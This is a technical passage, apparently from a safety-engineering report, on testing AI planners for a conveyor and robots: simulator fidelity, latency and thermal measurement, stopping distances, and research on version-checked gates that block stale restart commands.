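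Some developers now replace the physics solver with a world model, a neural network that generates the next camera image from the last one and the robot's action. *RoboWorld* (2026) replayed starting scenes from RoboArena, a project that tests policies on real robots, and used the language model GPT-4o to judge the generated videos. Its ranking of eight policies closely matched the real leaderboard. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations between simulated and real results for four kinds of policy on four tasks. The 20 starting positions per task came from the range used to train the simulator, so the study doesn't show whether the correlations hold outside it. Hickok also cites work in which released world models often predicted success in cases that had verifiably failed. This is the worst kind of error for testing a gate,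 because the generated video would show a harmless outcome for a harmful command.

Readers should check what a reported correlation compares. *BWM* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.978 between its world model and RoboTwin, another simulator, with no real robot involved. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared its simulation with real robots, on one task with three policies. Two policies succeeded both in simulation and on the real robots, and one failed in both. A fairly crude simulator could also have produced this result.

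Most of this work measures whether the robot completes its task. *MANIGUARD* (2026) also measured whether it did so safely, with three policies in four matched settings. Simulation and robot ranked the policies identically, with a correlation of 0.88 for safe success. One policy knocked over an object before opening a drawer both in simulation and on the robot, but the frequency of such events in simulation did not match the frequency on the robot. A team could therefore use a simulation of this quality to choose the safer of two controllers or to discover a harmful behavior, but not to show that accidents stay below a stated rate, which a safety case usually has to do.

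Agreement between the simulator and reality also becomes weaker evidence as designers tune against the simulator. According to *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026), even small differences between simulation and reality make it hard to improve a real robot by optimizing its simulated score. Designers who adjust a gate's thresholds until it stops failing on the bench presumably face the same problem. They may have fitted the gate to the simulator's errors, which is a reason to keep some real recordings out of the tuning.

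The plant changes too, as belts stretch and technicians replace motors. *Leveraging Hardware-in-the-Loop (HIL) Testing to Improve Model Fidelity and Accuracy*, Ashok's slides on testing solar and battery plants, describes model validation that starts with laboratory tests of single units and continues after commissioning with recurring checks against monitoring data. A similar routine for the conveyor could be as simple as replaying the recorded commands after every major repair and comparing the new speed curve with the old one.

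## Measuring the hardware: delay, actuator response and stopping

Hardware characterization means measuring how the actual processor, sensors, links and actuators behave, including their delays, limits and variation. Engineers enter the results in the bench's plant model so the simulated belt lags as the real one does. They also need these measurements to calculate whether a machine can stop before it hits something.

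### The reaction-time budget

Reaction time runs from an event in the plant to the first physical response. For a conveyor with an AI planner and a gate, it is the sum of six delays:

t_total = t_sensing + t_inference + t_gate + t_network + t_scan + t_actuator.

| Part | Starts when | Ends when | How to record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A carton leaves the light beam | The reading is in the planner's memory | Light sensor wired to a recorder, then a software timestamp |
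| Inference | The reading is in memory | The complete request leaves the planner | Software timestamps, including input preparation and waiting |
| Gate | The request leaves the planner | The gate releases the command | Software timestamps |
| Network | The gate releases the command | The message reaches the PLC's port | Packet capture at both ends |
| Controller scan | The message reaches the port | The PLC's output terminal switches | Packet capture, then a voltage probe on the terminal |
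| Actuator response | The terminal switches | The belt starts to move | Voltage probe, then a motion sensor on the belt |

Each part must end exactly where the next begins, because a delay in a gap goes uncounted. For example, a request may wait 80 ms for a busy graphics processor, and a timer that starts with the model's first calculation will miss that wait. *PhyAI* (2026), which describes software for running robot policies, therefore counts queueing and data transfer separately from inference. Its measure stops when the low-level controller accepts the commands, so engineers still have to add the time until the arm moves.

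Published latencies often cover even less. *TurboVLA* (2026) measures the time from when the images are already on the graphics processor to when the commands are ready there, which leaves out input preparation, transfer and communication. This is a fair way to compare models, but it does not give a reaction time. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2026), a feedback loop took 2.04 ms in simulation and 71.01 ms on the robot hardware. On the hardware, the camera took 62 ms and the model 1.95 ms, so a model twice as fast would have saved about 1 ms.

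In one test of a remotely steered car, most of the delay came from the actuator. Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, put motion sensors on the operator's steering wheel and on the steering wheel of a parked car. Over a commercial 5G network, the car's steering wheel began to turn an average of 306 ms after the operator's. The network took about 10 ms and the steering actuation about 270 ms.

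Provost and colleagues could not measure the 270 ms directly, so they subtracted the other parts from the total. The figure therefore includes any delay they overlooked. A better method is to measure every part separately and compare the sum with a measured total. *ExtremControl* (2026) did this for a humanoid robot that copies a person's movements. The parts added up to within 3 ms of the measured total, which was 54 ms with a motion-capture system. The largest part, 46 ms for the joints to follow their targets, came from a simulation, so the agreement also supports that part of the simulation.

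### Probes on the output, and separate clocks

A software log records when a program reached a given line. The PLC's log may show that the motor output was set at 10:15:03.120, but the terminal switches only at the end of the scan, or never if the output module has failed. A voltage probe on the terminal detects both the delay and the failure, and a motion sensor on the belt also detects a tripped breaker. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), which draws on a large data-collection effort, likewise recommends measuring the time from the command to the actual motion instead of relying on the algorithm's running time.

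Camera timestamps can also be wrong, because the exposure can happen before the moment the camera reports (*Realtime-VLA V2*, 2026). *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) describes a practical way to measure the camera's delay and the arm's on a real robot. The robot's camera films a printed marker on the moving arm and a screen showing a running time code. Comparing the time code in each picture with the logged time gives the camera's delay, and comparing the marker's movement with the logged joint commands gives the arm's. The camera's timestamp was off by 17.7 ms and reading out the image took another 32.8 ms, so a picture was about 50 ms old before the computer could use it. The arm started to respond 15.3 ± 5.4 ms after a command.

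Engineers should measure a probe's own delay before they trust it. Provost and colleagues mounted both of their motion sensors on the same steering wheel, where the true delay is zero, and the system reported 3.5 ms on average and 7.4 ms at worst. Their earlier system, which waited for a magnet to pass a fixed sensor, gave a median of almost 800 ms for a delay that the new one measured at 311 to 318 ms. They attribute the difference to how the old sensor detected the start of motion, which suggests that a poorly placed external probe can mislead as badly as a log.

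Unsynchronized clocks cause the other common error. If the PLC's clock runs 40 ms ahead of the gate's, a message that takes 5 ms to travel from the gate to the PLC appears to take 45 ms, and one that takes 5 ms in the opposite direction appears to take −35 ms. *Time Synchronization in modular collaborative robots* (2018) measures transport delay by subtracting the sending time recorded in each message from its arrival time, which works only once the clocks are synchronized.

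Where the cables are short enough, it is easiest to connect both the light sensor and the motor terminal to one recorder, such as an oscilloscope, so that a single clock times both signals. If the signals are recorded on distant computers, engineers have to synchronize the clocks and check the result. Provost and colleagues first used the Network Time Protocol, the usual method for office computers, and found errors of 0.3 to 0.4 ms on average but up to 4 ms. With satellite receivers on both units, the mean error fell to about 3 microseconds and the largest was below 13 microseconds. They checked this by sending the same electrical event to both units and comparing the timestamps. A packaging hall may have no satellite reception, but the Precision Time Protocol can synchronize suitable devices over a wired network.

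The check is needed at the end of the test as well as the beginning, because two free-running clocks whose rates differ by 20 parts per million drift apart by 72 ms in an hour. That is longer than most of the delays in the table.

The scan needs some care too. A message that arrives just after the PLC has read its inputs waits almost a full cycle for the next reading. *Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling* (2024) gives an upper limit for a chain of periodic tasks,

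t_chain ≤ Σ (P_j + R_j),

where P_j is the period of task j and R_j its worst-case response time. Suppose the gate checks its inbox every 20 ms and needs up to 2 ms, the PLC has a 10 ms scan and needs up to 4 ms, and the motor drive reads its input every 2 ms and needs 1 ms. The limit is 22 + 14 + 3 = 39 ms. Most trials will be faster. If the test script sends a command exactly every 100 ms, it may hit the same point of the scan each time and never meet the slow case, so the script should vary the sending times at random.

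Processor settings also affect delay. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) reports experiments in which variable clock speeds and hyperthreading, which lets one processor core run two programs at once, increased end-to-end delay. Engineers should measure with the settings the factory will use, even if other settings give better results.

### Running the model on its target processor

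The formula for periodic tasks needs a worst-case response time for every task, but usually no one can prove one for a learned model. According to Lee and colleagues, inference time depends on the input and has no tight mathematical bound. The response time therefore has to be measured on the computer that will run the model in the machine.

Calculated run times are a poor substitute for measured ones. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) measured a median run time of 225 ms for its policy on a desktop graphics card. For NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Thor, a computer for robots, it gives only a calculated minimum of 340 ms. The same calculation gives 108 ms for the desktop card, less than half the measured time. If the ratio were similar on the Jetson, the policy would take about 710 ms there.

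*VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest set of measurements so far. The team ran 18 open vision-language-action models on a real Jetson AGX Thor and on a small computer with an AMD processor. The models received recorded camera images and robot state, and no robot moved. On each call, a model returns a chunk, which is a short series of future movements. Six of the results show the range (times in milliseconds).

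| Model | How it produces a chunk | Jetson, median | Jetson, 5th to 95th percentile | Spread over 24 images | AMD, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | Refines the whole chunk in a few steps | 77 | 76–79 | 3% | 206 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | All at once | 250 | 243–360 | 10% | 495 |
| π0.5 | Refines the whole chunk in a few steps | 405 | 392–426 | 2% | 781 |
| MolmoAct2, token version | One piece at a time | 1,275 | 1,271–1,281 | 122% | 1,830 |
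| DeepThinkVLA | Writes out reasoning, then acts | 2,396 | 2,384–2,411 | 20% | 5,828 |
| VLA-0 | One piece at a time | 6,293 | 6,244–6,310 | 12% | 17,889 |

The time per call for the token version of MolmoAct2 depends on the scene, because the scene affects how many pieces the model generates. Over 24 images from one robot episode, the time varied by 122% of the median (in runs with the model's usual acceleration switched on). The percentiles don't show this variation because they come from repeated calls with a single image, for which the timing was extremely regular. A team that times its model on one test image can miss the variation completely, so the test set should include crowded, dark and unusual scenes. The study also made at most 100 timed calls per configuration, so it provides little evidence about delays that occur once in a thousand calls.

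A model's size barely predicts its speed. Parameter count explained 9% of the variation in latency on the Jetson and 15% on the AMD board. Results from one board also don't carry over to the other. Most models ran faster on the Jetson, but four of the 19 configurations ran faster on the AMD board.

Models take longer when they write more. *LiteVLA-H* (2026), a model for drones, took 50.65 ms on an older Jetson AGX Orin to output one action, and about 165 ms when it also described the scene in three sentences. An engineer who times only the action output will underestimate the delay whenever the system also asks for a description.

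A model that returns movements in chunks can keep up with the robot and still react slowly. π0.5 returns 50 movements per call, which keeps the robot busy for 2.5 seconds at 20 movements a second, so Xu and colleagues count it among the ten configurations that keep up on the Jetson. But suppose the robot waits for each chunk and carries it out completely, and an obstacle appears just after the camera takes its picture. The model computes for 0.4 seconds, the robot moves for 2.5 seconds, and the model computes for another 0.4 seconds, so 3.3 seconds pass before the first movement that takes the obstacle into account. Developers can shorten this delay by requesting a new chunk earlier. In a test with a real two-armed robot, *vla.cpp* (2026) used chunks of eight movements, of which the robot carried out seven. Each chunk took about 470 ms on a Jetson AGX Orin.

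#### Lower precision and limited memory

To fit a model onto a small computer, developers store its numbers with fewer bits and let a compiler rearrange the calculations. In Xu and colleagues' tests, these steps and specialized software cut the time for π0.5 from 318 to 44 ms, with a chunk of only ten movements. The outputs changed slightly. On a scale where 1 means the same direction of movement, agreement with the 16-bit results was at least 0.998 for 8-bit numbers and at least 0.93 for 4-bit numbers.

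Compilation also made some of π0.5's outputs on the Jetson differ between two separately started runs, by enough to flip the gripper command from open to closed or the reverse. Repeated calls within one run differed very little. The study compared outputs on 11 images and did not test whether a robot would have failed its task. Still, commands recorded on a desktop are not a reliable sample of the commands the robot's own computer will produce, and testers should restart the program several times during a test series.

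A model that fits in memory may still be slow, because the processor has to read the model's weights again for every step. On the Jetson, these reads were the main limit on how fast the model generated actions. The CPU and GPU share the same memory, so a program copying camera images at the same time would presumably slow the model further. The timing test should therefore run with all the usual programs active, including the gate.

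#### Heat

For most models, the timed calls in *VLA-HWBench* took no more than 90 seconds, too short for many heat problems to appear. In *ThermE*, Lu, Wang and Liu (2026) put a Jetson AGX Orin in a chamber at 48 °C and ran a language model on it for 150 minutes, without a robot. After 22 minutes the chip reached 98.6 °C and the board began to lower its clock speeds. Between minutes 45 and 150, the wait for the first piece of an answer rose to 2.43 times its reference value. The clock speeds recovered only after a restart.

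In *Seeing at the Edge* (2026), a Raspberry Pi running a vision-language model on its main processor began to slow down after 14 to 17 minutes and lost about 24% of its speed. A Jetson in the same study stayed below about 65 °C. Whether heat matters depends on the board, the enclosure and the surrounding air, so engineers should run the timing test in the real enclosure, at the highest temperature they expect, until the readings stop rising.

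The rest of the software slows down too. Lu and colleagues found that when only the graphics processor was working, each degree it warmed came with a rise of 0.86 degrees in the main processor, because the two share a heat sink. The survey *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026) describes how lower clock speeds then delay other control programs, even if the model's workload has not changed. A gate on the same board could therefore slow down while the model's proposals are getting older.

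Delay can have severe consequences for a moving machine. In a simulation in *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat* (2026), a robot that always used its largest object detector went 12.5 seconds without an on-time detection in 45 °C air, and 91 seconds at 55 °C. Nobody has confirmed these figures on a real robot, and they depend on how the simulation models cooling.

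#### What the delay does to the policy

Once engineers know the delay, they should add it to the bench and measure its effect on the controller. *vla.cpp* describes a method that runs the model on a desktop card and holds each chunk back for a chosen time before sending it to the real robot. This changes the delay while keeping the model and its number format the same.

The effect of a delay depends heavily on what the robot does while it waits. *Homeward* (2026) measured this in simulation. In a test with a drifting camera, a delay of 0.25 seconds changed the success rate by between −3.3 and +0.3 points if the robot held still while its policy computed. When the robot kept moving and the unmodified policies worked from observations 0.25 seconds old, their success rates fell by 15 to 48 points, because they had planned from a position the robot had already left. Holding still solves this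 for an arm above a table, but it doesn't stop an approaching person or a running belt.

Some policies are much more sensitive to delay. The robot policy in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran smoothly with a total delay of about 40 ms, most of it from the cameras. Raising inference time from about 5 to 60 ms made the robot's movements jittery and substantially reduced its performance.

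### Actuator response and stopping distance

To characterize an actuator, engineers send it a sudden command and record the motion. For the belt motor, this gives the dead time before anything moves, the time to reach a set fraction of the commanded speed, such as 90%, and the final speed. Repeating the test with larger commands shows where the motor saturates. The trials should cover both an empty and a full belt, and both a cold and a warm motor.

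Robot arms also lag while they move. *Realtime-VLA V2* explains that many light arms correct their position in proportion to their distance from the target. The arm therefore trails behind a moving target, and it trails further the more gently its controller is set. This lag adds more delay than communication does. In simple tasks, according to *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, each additional 100 ms of gripper delay adds about 200 ms to a pick-and-place, because the gripper must close once and open once.

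For a stopping test, the machine runs at its highest permitted speed v with its heaviest load, and a sensor records its position from the stop command until it stops. If it travels a distance s after the brake takes hold, its average deceleration is a = v²/(2s). The stopping-distance formula, d = vτ + v²/(2a) + margin, uses this deceleration and the measured reaction time τ.

Or's warehouse robot needed 0.95 m at 1.2 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.25 s and braking at 1.6 m/s². The next table varies the reaction time and the braking.

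| Case | Travel during the delay | Braking | Margin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.30 m | 0.45 m | 0.20 m | 0.95 m |
| Delay of 0.40 s | 0.48 m | 0.45 m | 0.20 m | 1.13 m |
| Braking at 1.2 m/s² | 0.30 m | 0.60 m | 0.20 m | 1.10 m |
| Both | 0.48 m | 0.60 m | 0.20 m | 1.28 m |

A hot processor could easily add the 0.15 s in the second row, and a dusty floor or a heavier pallet could weaken the braking as in the third row. Both effects may well occur together on a summer afternoon.

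Reliable clearance is the measured distance minus its uncertainty. The scanner reads 1.0 m and may be wrong by 0.2 m, so the robot has 0.8 m of reliable clearance, which is less than every row of the table requires. A gate that compared the raw 1.0 m reading with the required 0.95 m would wrongly release the command.

The gate could also lower the speed. At 1.0 m/s the robot needs 0.25 + 0.31 + 0.20 = 0.76 m, which fits. But if the true delay is 0.40 s and the true deceleration is 1.2 m/s², it needs 1.02 m even at the lower speed. A gate that uses average values from a cool morning will underestimate the distance in this way, so the formula should use the longest delay and the weakest braking within the planned conditions.

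### Separation between people and machines

The warehouse calculation assumes that the obstacle stands still, but people walk and reach. For safeguards such as light curtains, the rules are in ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the third edition of the standard ISO 13855. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide by a maker of safety equipment, gives the main formula:

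S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z.

S is the separation distance, the minimum distance between the hazard and the point where a safeguard detects a person. K is the speed of approach, 1,600 mm/s for walking and 2,000 mm/s for a reaching arm. D_DS is how far a hand or foot can get past the safeguard before the safeguard responds. Z covers factors such as measurement uncertainty and a brake that loses torque.

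T is the overall system response time, from the moment the sensing function responds until the machine has reduced the risk as intended, which may be before it stops completely. Engineers can calculate T by adding the response time of the safety controls, the machine's stopping time and a tolerance. If they measure T instead, they use the highest of ten measurements.

Suppose a light curtain protects the crushing point of the conveyor. The safety controls respond in 0.05 s and the belt stops within another 0.25 s, tolerances included, so T is 0.30 s. Let D_DS be 100 mm and Z be 50 mm. At the speed of a reaching arm, S is 750 mm. Because this is more than 500 mm, the standard allows S to be recalculated at walking speed, which gives 630 mm.

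This sum includes neither the planner's inference time nor the gate's delay. When somebody breaks the light beam, the safety controls stop the belt directly, whether the planner takes 77 ms or six seconds.

If a camera and a learned model were the only means of detecting the person, the model's inference time would count toward T, along with the camera and network delays. The 405 ms of π0.5 alone would add about 650 mm to the separation distance, and the 6.3 seconds of VLA-0 would add 10 m. It would also be unclear which value to use, because ISO defines response time as a maximum, and the highest of ten measurements is weak evidence of the maximum for a model whose inference time more than doubles with some images. This is a good reason to keep such models out of the chain from detection to stop, regardless of whether they would recognize the person.

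A planner outside the chain can still affect T through its commands. If it commands a higher belt speed, the belt takes longer to stop. Engineers therefore have to measure the stopping time at the highest speed the controls below the planner permit, and those controls have to enforce that limit.

For a hazard that moves toward the person, the 2024 edition adds a term S_M for the distance the machine itself travels. If the robot isn't accelerating when the safety function responds,

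S_M = v₀T − (d/2)t_m²,

where v₀ is its starting speed, d here its deceleration and t_m the braking time. Take the warehouse robot again and assume that its whole 0.25 s delay lies in the safety controls. It then brakes for 0.75 s, so T is 1.0 s and S_M is 1,200 − 450 = 750 mm. This equals the 0.30 and 0.45 m from the stopping formula. But a person walking toward the robot covers another 1,600 mm in that second, which brings the required distance to 2.35 m before D_DS and Z.

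ISO applies the formula only to people aged 14 and older and does not cover running, jumping or falling. It also excludes failures of mechanical parts, so a correctly calculated distance does not protect people if a brake fails.

### The conditions behind the numbers

A measured delay or stopping distance describes one unit under the test conditions. The test record should therefore include the serial number, software version, model file and its number format, power setting, air temperature, load, run duration and number of trials. These details define the operating envelope, the range of conditions within which engineers can claim that the result holds.

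Other units of the same type may differ, for instance because a technician applied less thermal paste under the processor or adjusted a brake more loosely. Measuring several units gives some idea of the variation. If only one is available, a larger margin is sensible, though its size is a matter of judgment.

A brake's performance must be measured repeatedly as it wears, because testing a new brake can't establish how it will perform after a million stops. Tests also can't establish how hardware will perform at temperatures they didn't cover. A Jetson that stays below 65 °C on an open desk may slow down within half an hour in a closed cabinet beside an oven, and extrapolating from the desk measurements won't show when the board will start to lower its clock speeds.

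These measurements also don't show whether the command was wise. On a perfectly characterized conveyor, a restart command can reach the motor within 39 ms and start the belt on time while a technician's hand is still in the jam.

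## Testing whether a command is still valid when it takes effect

Suppose the planner decides to restart the conveyor while the line is in running mode, and a few seconds later an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The restart command is now stale, but it is still well formed and comes from an authorized planner, so a gate that checks only the command will let it through.

Luca D'Agati and colleagues at the University of Messina tested this case in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, released in October 2026. They ran the gate and the controllers as software on servers and small computers, and nothing physical moved in any of the tests.

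### From decision to effect

D'Agati and colleagues distinguish five moments in a command's lifecycle. The times below are invented and describe a restart that waits about eight seconds for a person to confirm it.

| Moment | On the conveyor | Example time |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The planner settles on a restart, assuming that the line is in running mode | 0 ms |
| Validation | The gate checks the age of the request and its conditions | 20 ms |
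| Last check | After the confirmation, the gate reads the line state once more | 8,000 ms |
| Release | The gate passes the command on | 8,002 ms |
| Effect | The motor starts to act on the command | 8,012 ms |

The effect of a pause depends on when the operator presses the button. A pause at 10 ms makes validation fail. A pause at 3,000 ms comes too late for validation, but the last check detects it. At 8,001 ms, the gate has already read the line state, so it misses the pause and releases a stale command. A pause at 8,006 ms comes after a correct release, but the belt still starts on a paused line, which D'Agati and colleagues call a stale effect. By 8,020 ms the belt is running, and a pause stops it in the usual way.

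The unprotected interval in this example is the 12 ms from the last check to the effect, plus any delay before the line state reaches the gate. The PLC holds the authoritative value in its own memory and sends every change to a database, which the gate reads. If a change takes 15 ms to reach the database, the gate reads at 8,000 ms the PLC's value from 7,985 ms, and the unprotected interval lasts 27 ms. A faster gate could shorten this by at most 2 ms, the time between its last check and the release.

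An age limit on requests stops a command that has sat in a queue for an hour, but it does not guarantee that a newer command is still valid, since an operator can pause the line one millisecond after the decision. The limit has to allow for differences between the planner's and gate's clocks. If a request may be at most 10,000 ms old and the clocks can differ by 50 ms, the gate should refuse any request that appears older than 9,950 ms. The limit must also be longer than the normal delivery time. In one network test, the delay exceeded the limit and the gate refused valid commands.

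### Pauses that an operator undoes

Suppose the operator pauses the line at 3,000 ms, pulls out a crushed carton and resumes the line at 7,000 ms. At the last check the line is in running mode again, so every condition in the request holds. But the planner decided on the restart before anybody had worked on the machine. Policy determines whether the old command may still run. If it may not, the gate needs to detect that the line stopped in between, which it can't do from the current line state alone.

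A state version, a counter that goes up each time the state changes, can show that the line was paused and resumed after the gate validated the request. If the counter is at 17 when the gate validates the request, the pause raises it to 18 and the resumption to 19. At the last check, the gate rejects the command because the counter is no longer at 17. If the command runs anyway, D'Agati and colleagues count a history violation. They separate these cases from stale effects because the line is in running mode when the belt starts.

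Under these definitions, the comparison starts at validation, so it does not detect a pause that someone undoes between decision and validation. A gate that waits for the confirmation before validating would not detect the operator's four seconds at the machine. A better gate validates the request on arrival and repeats the check after the confirmation.

### Three places for the last check

In the simplest arrangement, the gate makes the last check. It reads its copy of the plant state and sends the PLC an unconditional command, so there is always an interval in which the plant can change before the command takes effect. The database can also check the state and record the authorization in a single step that no update can interrupt, which D'Agati and colleagues call an atomic commit. This lets an auditor establish exactly which changes came before the authorization and which came after, but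 the line can still change while the command travels to the PLC.

An interlock moves the check into the PLC. The PLC program tests whether the line is in running mode and, if it is, switches the motor output in the same scan. The line can't be paused between these two steps because they happen in one scan and the PLC itself holds the line state. However, the interlock tests only the line's current mode, so it misses a pause that the operator has already undone.

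The third arrangement is a version-conditional command. The gate reads the line state and its version, here 17, and sends the PLC a restart command that is valid only for that version. In the scan that would start the belt, the PLC compares the number with its own counter and rejects the command if they differ. Web servers and databases have long used the same technique to stop one user from overwriting another's changes. In the Messina design, the planner never communicates with the PLC, so the gate finds the version that corresponds to the planner's conditions.

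For this to work, the PLC must be the only device that writes the line state, and its counter must advance on every relevant change. The copy that the gate reads must carry each value together with its version number. The PLC must not reuse a version number while an old command could still carry it, and it must check the number and start the action in the same scan. Testers should look for violations of each condition, such as a second controller that can write the line state.

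The PLC can protect only the state that it holds itself. A restart may also depend on which product is currently scheduled for the station, but that information is held in the manufacturing execution system, the software that manages production orders. The PLC has at most a copy, so the scheduled product can still change during an unprotected interval.

### Scheduling the changes in advance

A gate's decisions should be checked against an answer set independently of the gate, so D'Agati and colleagues fix the correct decision before each trial. The gate must refuse the restart if the script will pause the line before the planned release, and let the command pass if the conditions stay true throughout. The researchers test every kind of gate with the same requests and scheduled changes, so differences in the results come from the gate.

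The valid trials matter because a gate that refuses everything never releases a stale command. Testers therefore need two rates:

stale-release rate = invalidated requests released / all invalidated requests

wrong-refusal rate = valid requests refused / all valid requests

Trials in which a pause was undone belong in neither rate, because the right answer depends on the policy. For the tests at the controller, D'Agati and colleagues judge by the controller's own state in the scan that carries out the command. The gate's copy of that state would be a poor reference because it may be out of date in the cases that matter.

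It helps to include gates that ought to fail, because if a gate without any check passes, the test schedule is at fault. In 100 trials with a pause before the release, a gate without any check and a gate with only an age limit released every stale restart. The gates that checked the line state released none, and they refused no valid command in the 100 valid trials.

The timing of the pauses largely determines the result. Suppose the unprotected interval lasts 10 ms. If the script spreads its pauses evenly over 20 ms that include this interval, half of them escape. If it spreads them over 200 ms, 5% escape, although the gate is the same. The script should therefore step through many delays, and the tester should report the delays at which pauses escape, because an overall percentage is a poor guide to another installation.

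A scheduled change can also miss its intended time. In one experiment on the server, D'Agati and colleagues wrote invalidating changes to the database after validation. The gate blocked every change that came before its last check. The release followed that check by only 1 to 2 ms, and no change landed in that interval because each needed a network round trip to take effect. They therefore report the length of the interval and do not claim that the gate handled changes within it. To test undone pauses, they made the gate wait while they paused and resumed the line. A gate that checked only values released all 250 commands, while one that compared versions released none. Both gates released all 125 valid commands.

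Version numbers also show the order of events. When the gate and the database run on computers with separate clocks, timestamps may not show whether a pause came before the check. The database numbers every change, and the gate records the number it read, so the order is clear without synchronized clocks.

### Results at the controller

The main experiment used an emulated controller, a program that held the line state, ran a scan every 10 ms and sent changes in that state to the gate's database. It communicated over OPC UA, a common standard for industrial equipment. All components ran on one server, with an artificial network delay of about half a millisecond at each connection, so this was roughly a SIL test. The script paused the line 0 to 200 ms after submitting the restart. In a second series, it also resumed the line shortly after pausing it.

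| How the controller handled the command | Ran on a paused line, after a pause | Ran on a paused line, before the resumption | Ran after an undone pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional command | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 | 277 of 1,000 |
| Interlock in the scan | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 | 285 of 1,000 |
| Version-conditional command | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |

The gate had checked its copy of the line state before every one of these commands, but the unconditional command still ran on a paused line in about half of the trials. Each of the two checks at the controller prevented this. When a pause had been undone, the interlock was no better than no check at the controller. All valid commands ran in all three arrangements.

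The zeros in the table are less informative than they look, because a program that compares two version numbers and refuses a command when they differ cannot run an out-of-date command. D'Agati and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the results as conformance tests, which establish that the version number arrives intact and that valid commands still run. How strong the statistical evidence is from 1,100 trials without a failure is a separate question. The location and width of the unprotected interval are the measurements that could have come out differently.

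On the server, at least half of the pauses were missed if they came 6 to 16 ms after the request. The team repeated the test with the gate and the emulated controller on a second computer. At least half of the pauses were then missed at 20 to 40 ms over local Wi-Fi, and from 160 ms up to 200 ms, the longest delay tested, over a long-distance connection. The interval was wider over Wi-Fi than on the server, but only 44 of the 180 unconditional commands sent over Wi-Fi (24%) ran on a paused line, compared with 52% on the server. These percentages alone would wrongly suggest that the server had the wider interval.

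#### A software PLC

Because an emulated controller might behave in ways that no PLC does, the team repeated the test with OpenPLC, a program that turns an ordinary computer into a PLC. They wrote the check in Structured Text, a standard PLC language, and ran it every 10 ms. About one in six unconditional commands acted on a paused line. With the interlock and with the version-conditional command, none of 180 did.

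The "effect" in this test was only a write to a memory register, so D'Agati and colleagues conclude that the test confirms the scan boundary of a software PLC but does not show how a physical controller behaves. On a real line, the output module, the motor drive and the belt would each add a delay after the scan, and the line can change during that time. If a pause arrives then, the stop function has to stop a belt that is about to move. The researchers name a field trial with a physical PLC and wired inputs and outputs as the next experiment.

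The OpenPLC program also had a weakness that the trials could not expose. Its version counter returns to zero whenever the PLC reboots, and it overflows after about 327 seconds. If a restart command for version 5 is in a queue when a technician reboots the PLC, the PLC can accept that old command once the counter reaches 5 again. Nobody rebooted the PLC during the trials, and the commands expired long before the counter could overflow. For a factory, the team recommends a reboot number that survives power loss and a counter too large to overflow within the lifetime of a command. A HIL test of the real PLC should include a reboot with a command in the queue.

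### What version checks cost

A version check can also reject valid commands. If the counter covers the whole cell, any temperature reading that arrives between validation and the last check increments the counter, and the gate rejects a restart that has nothing to do with temperature.

Let λ be the number of updates per second that advance the counter and Δ the time between the two version readings. If the updates arrive at random, the probability that none arrives during Δ is exp(−λΔ), so the gate refuses a valid command with probability

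1 − exp(−λΔ).

If the updates are evenly spaced, the probability is λΔ, up to a maximum of 1. At 100 updates per second, for example, one arrives every 10 ms, so an 8.6 ms interval that starts at a random moment has an 86% chance of containing an update.

D'Agati and colleagues tested this on two small computers, a Raspberry Pi 4 and a VisionFive 2, with the gate confined to one processor core. The boards ran 148 to 168 checks per second, about a sixth of the rate on a server core. One check took about 6 ms from request to answer, which is fast enough for a conveyor that restarts a few times an hour. But a slower gate leaves more time for unrelated updates to occur. The table compares the refusals they measured when one counter covered the whole cell with those the formula predicts. The predictions for both update rates use the Δ from the runs at 100 updates per second.

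| Board | Updates per second | Δ | Predicted, random updates | Predicted, regular updates | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 4 | 20 | 8.6 ms | 16% | 17% | 14% |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | 100 | 8.6 ms | 58% | 86% | 99% |
| VisionFive 2 | 20 | 9.9 ms | 18% | 20% | 26% |
| VisionFive 2 | 100 | 9.9 ms | 63% | 99% | 95% |

Each measured value comes from 100 trials, so chance accounts for some of the differences, but not all of them. When the team repeated the tests with 1,200 trials per setting, even the better of the two formulas predicted too few refusals in ten of twelve comparisons, by 3.5 to 12.6 percentage points. To check whether unusually long delays were responsible, the team used the whole range of measured delays instead of the median, which changed the prediction by at most 2.4 points.

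They suspect that the gate reads the first version shortly before their measurement of Δ begins, but they have not isolated the cause. With regular updates, a refusal rate of 99% corresponds to an interval of 9.9 ms, only 1.3 ms longer than the one they measured, so a small amount of unmeasured time would be enough to explain the result.

The shortfall matters if the planner may retry. If attempts succeed or fail independently, a command needs 1/(1 − p) attempts on average, where p is the probability of refusal. That gives 2.4 attempts at 58%, about 7 at 86% and 100 at 99%. A planner that takes a second to reconsider after each refusal would therefore need more than a minute and a half on average at 99%, compared with seven seconds or less at the refusal rates predicted by the formula. The formula is good enough to rule out a design, but engineers should measure the refusal rate on the real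 board before they rely on a favourable prediction.

#### Choosing what the version covers

Most wrong refusals disappear if the counter covers only what the command depends on. For the restart, this could be the states of the line and the gripper. With such a counter, neither board refused a valid command because of unrelated updates.

Even then, the gate can refuse valid commands when a measured quantity changes constantly. Suppose the restart also requires a pressure below 250. When the pressure moves from 180 to 181 and back, each change raises the counter, and the gate refuses the restart although the pressure is well below the limit. D'Agati and colleagues replayed a recording from a hydraulic test rig in which the pressure never crossed the limit they had set. With an update every 10 ms, the gate refused 37% of the valid commands, as many as with a single counter for the whole cell.

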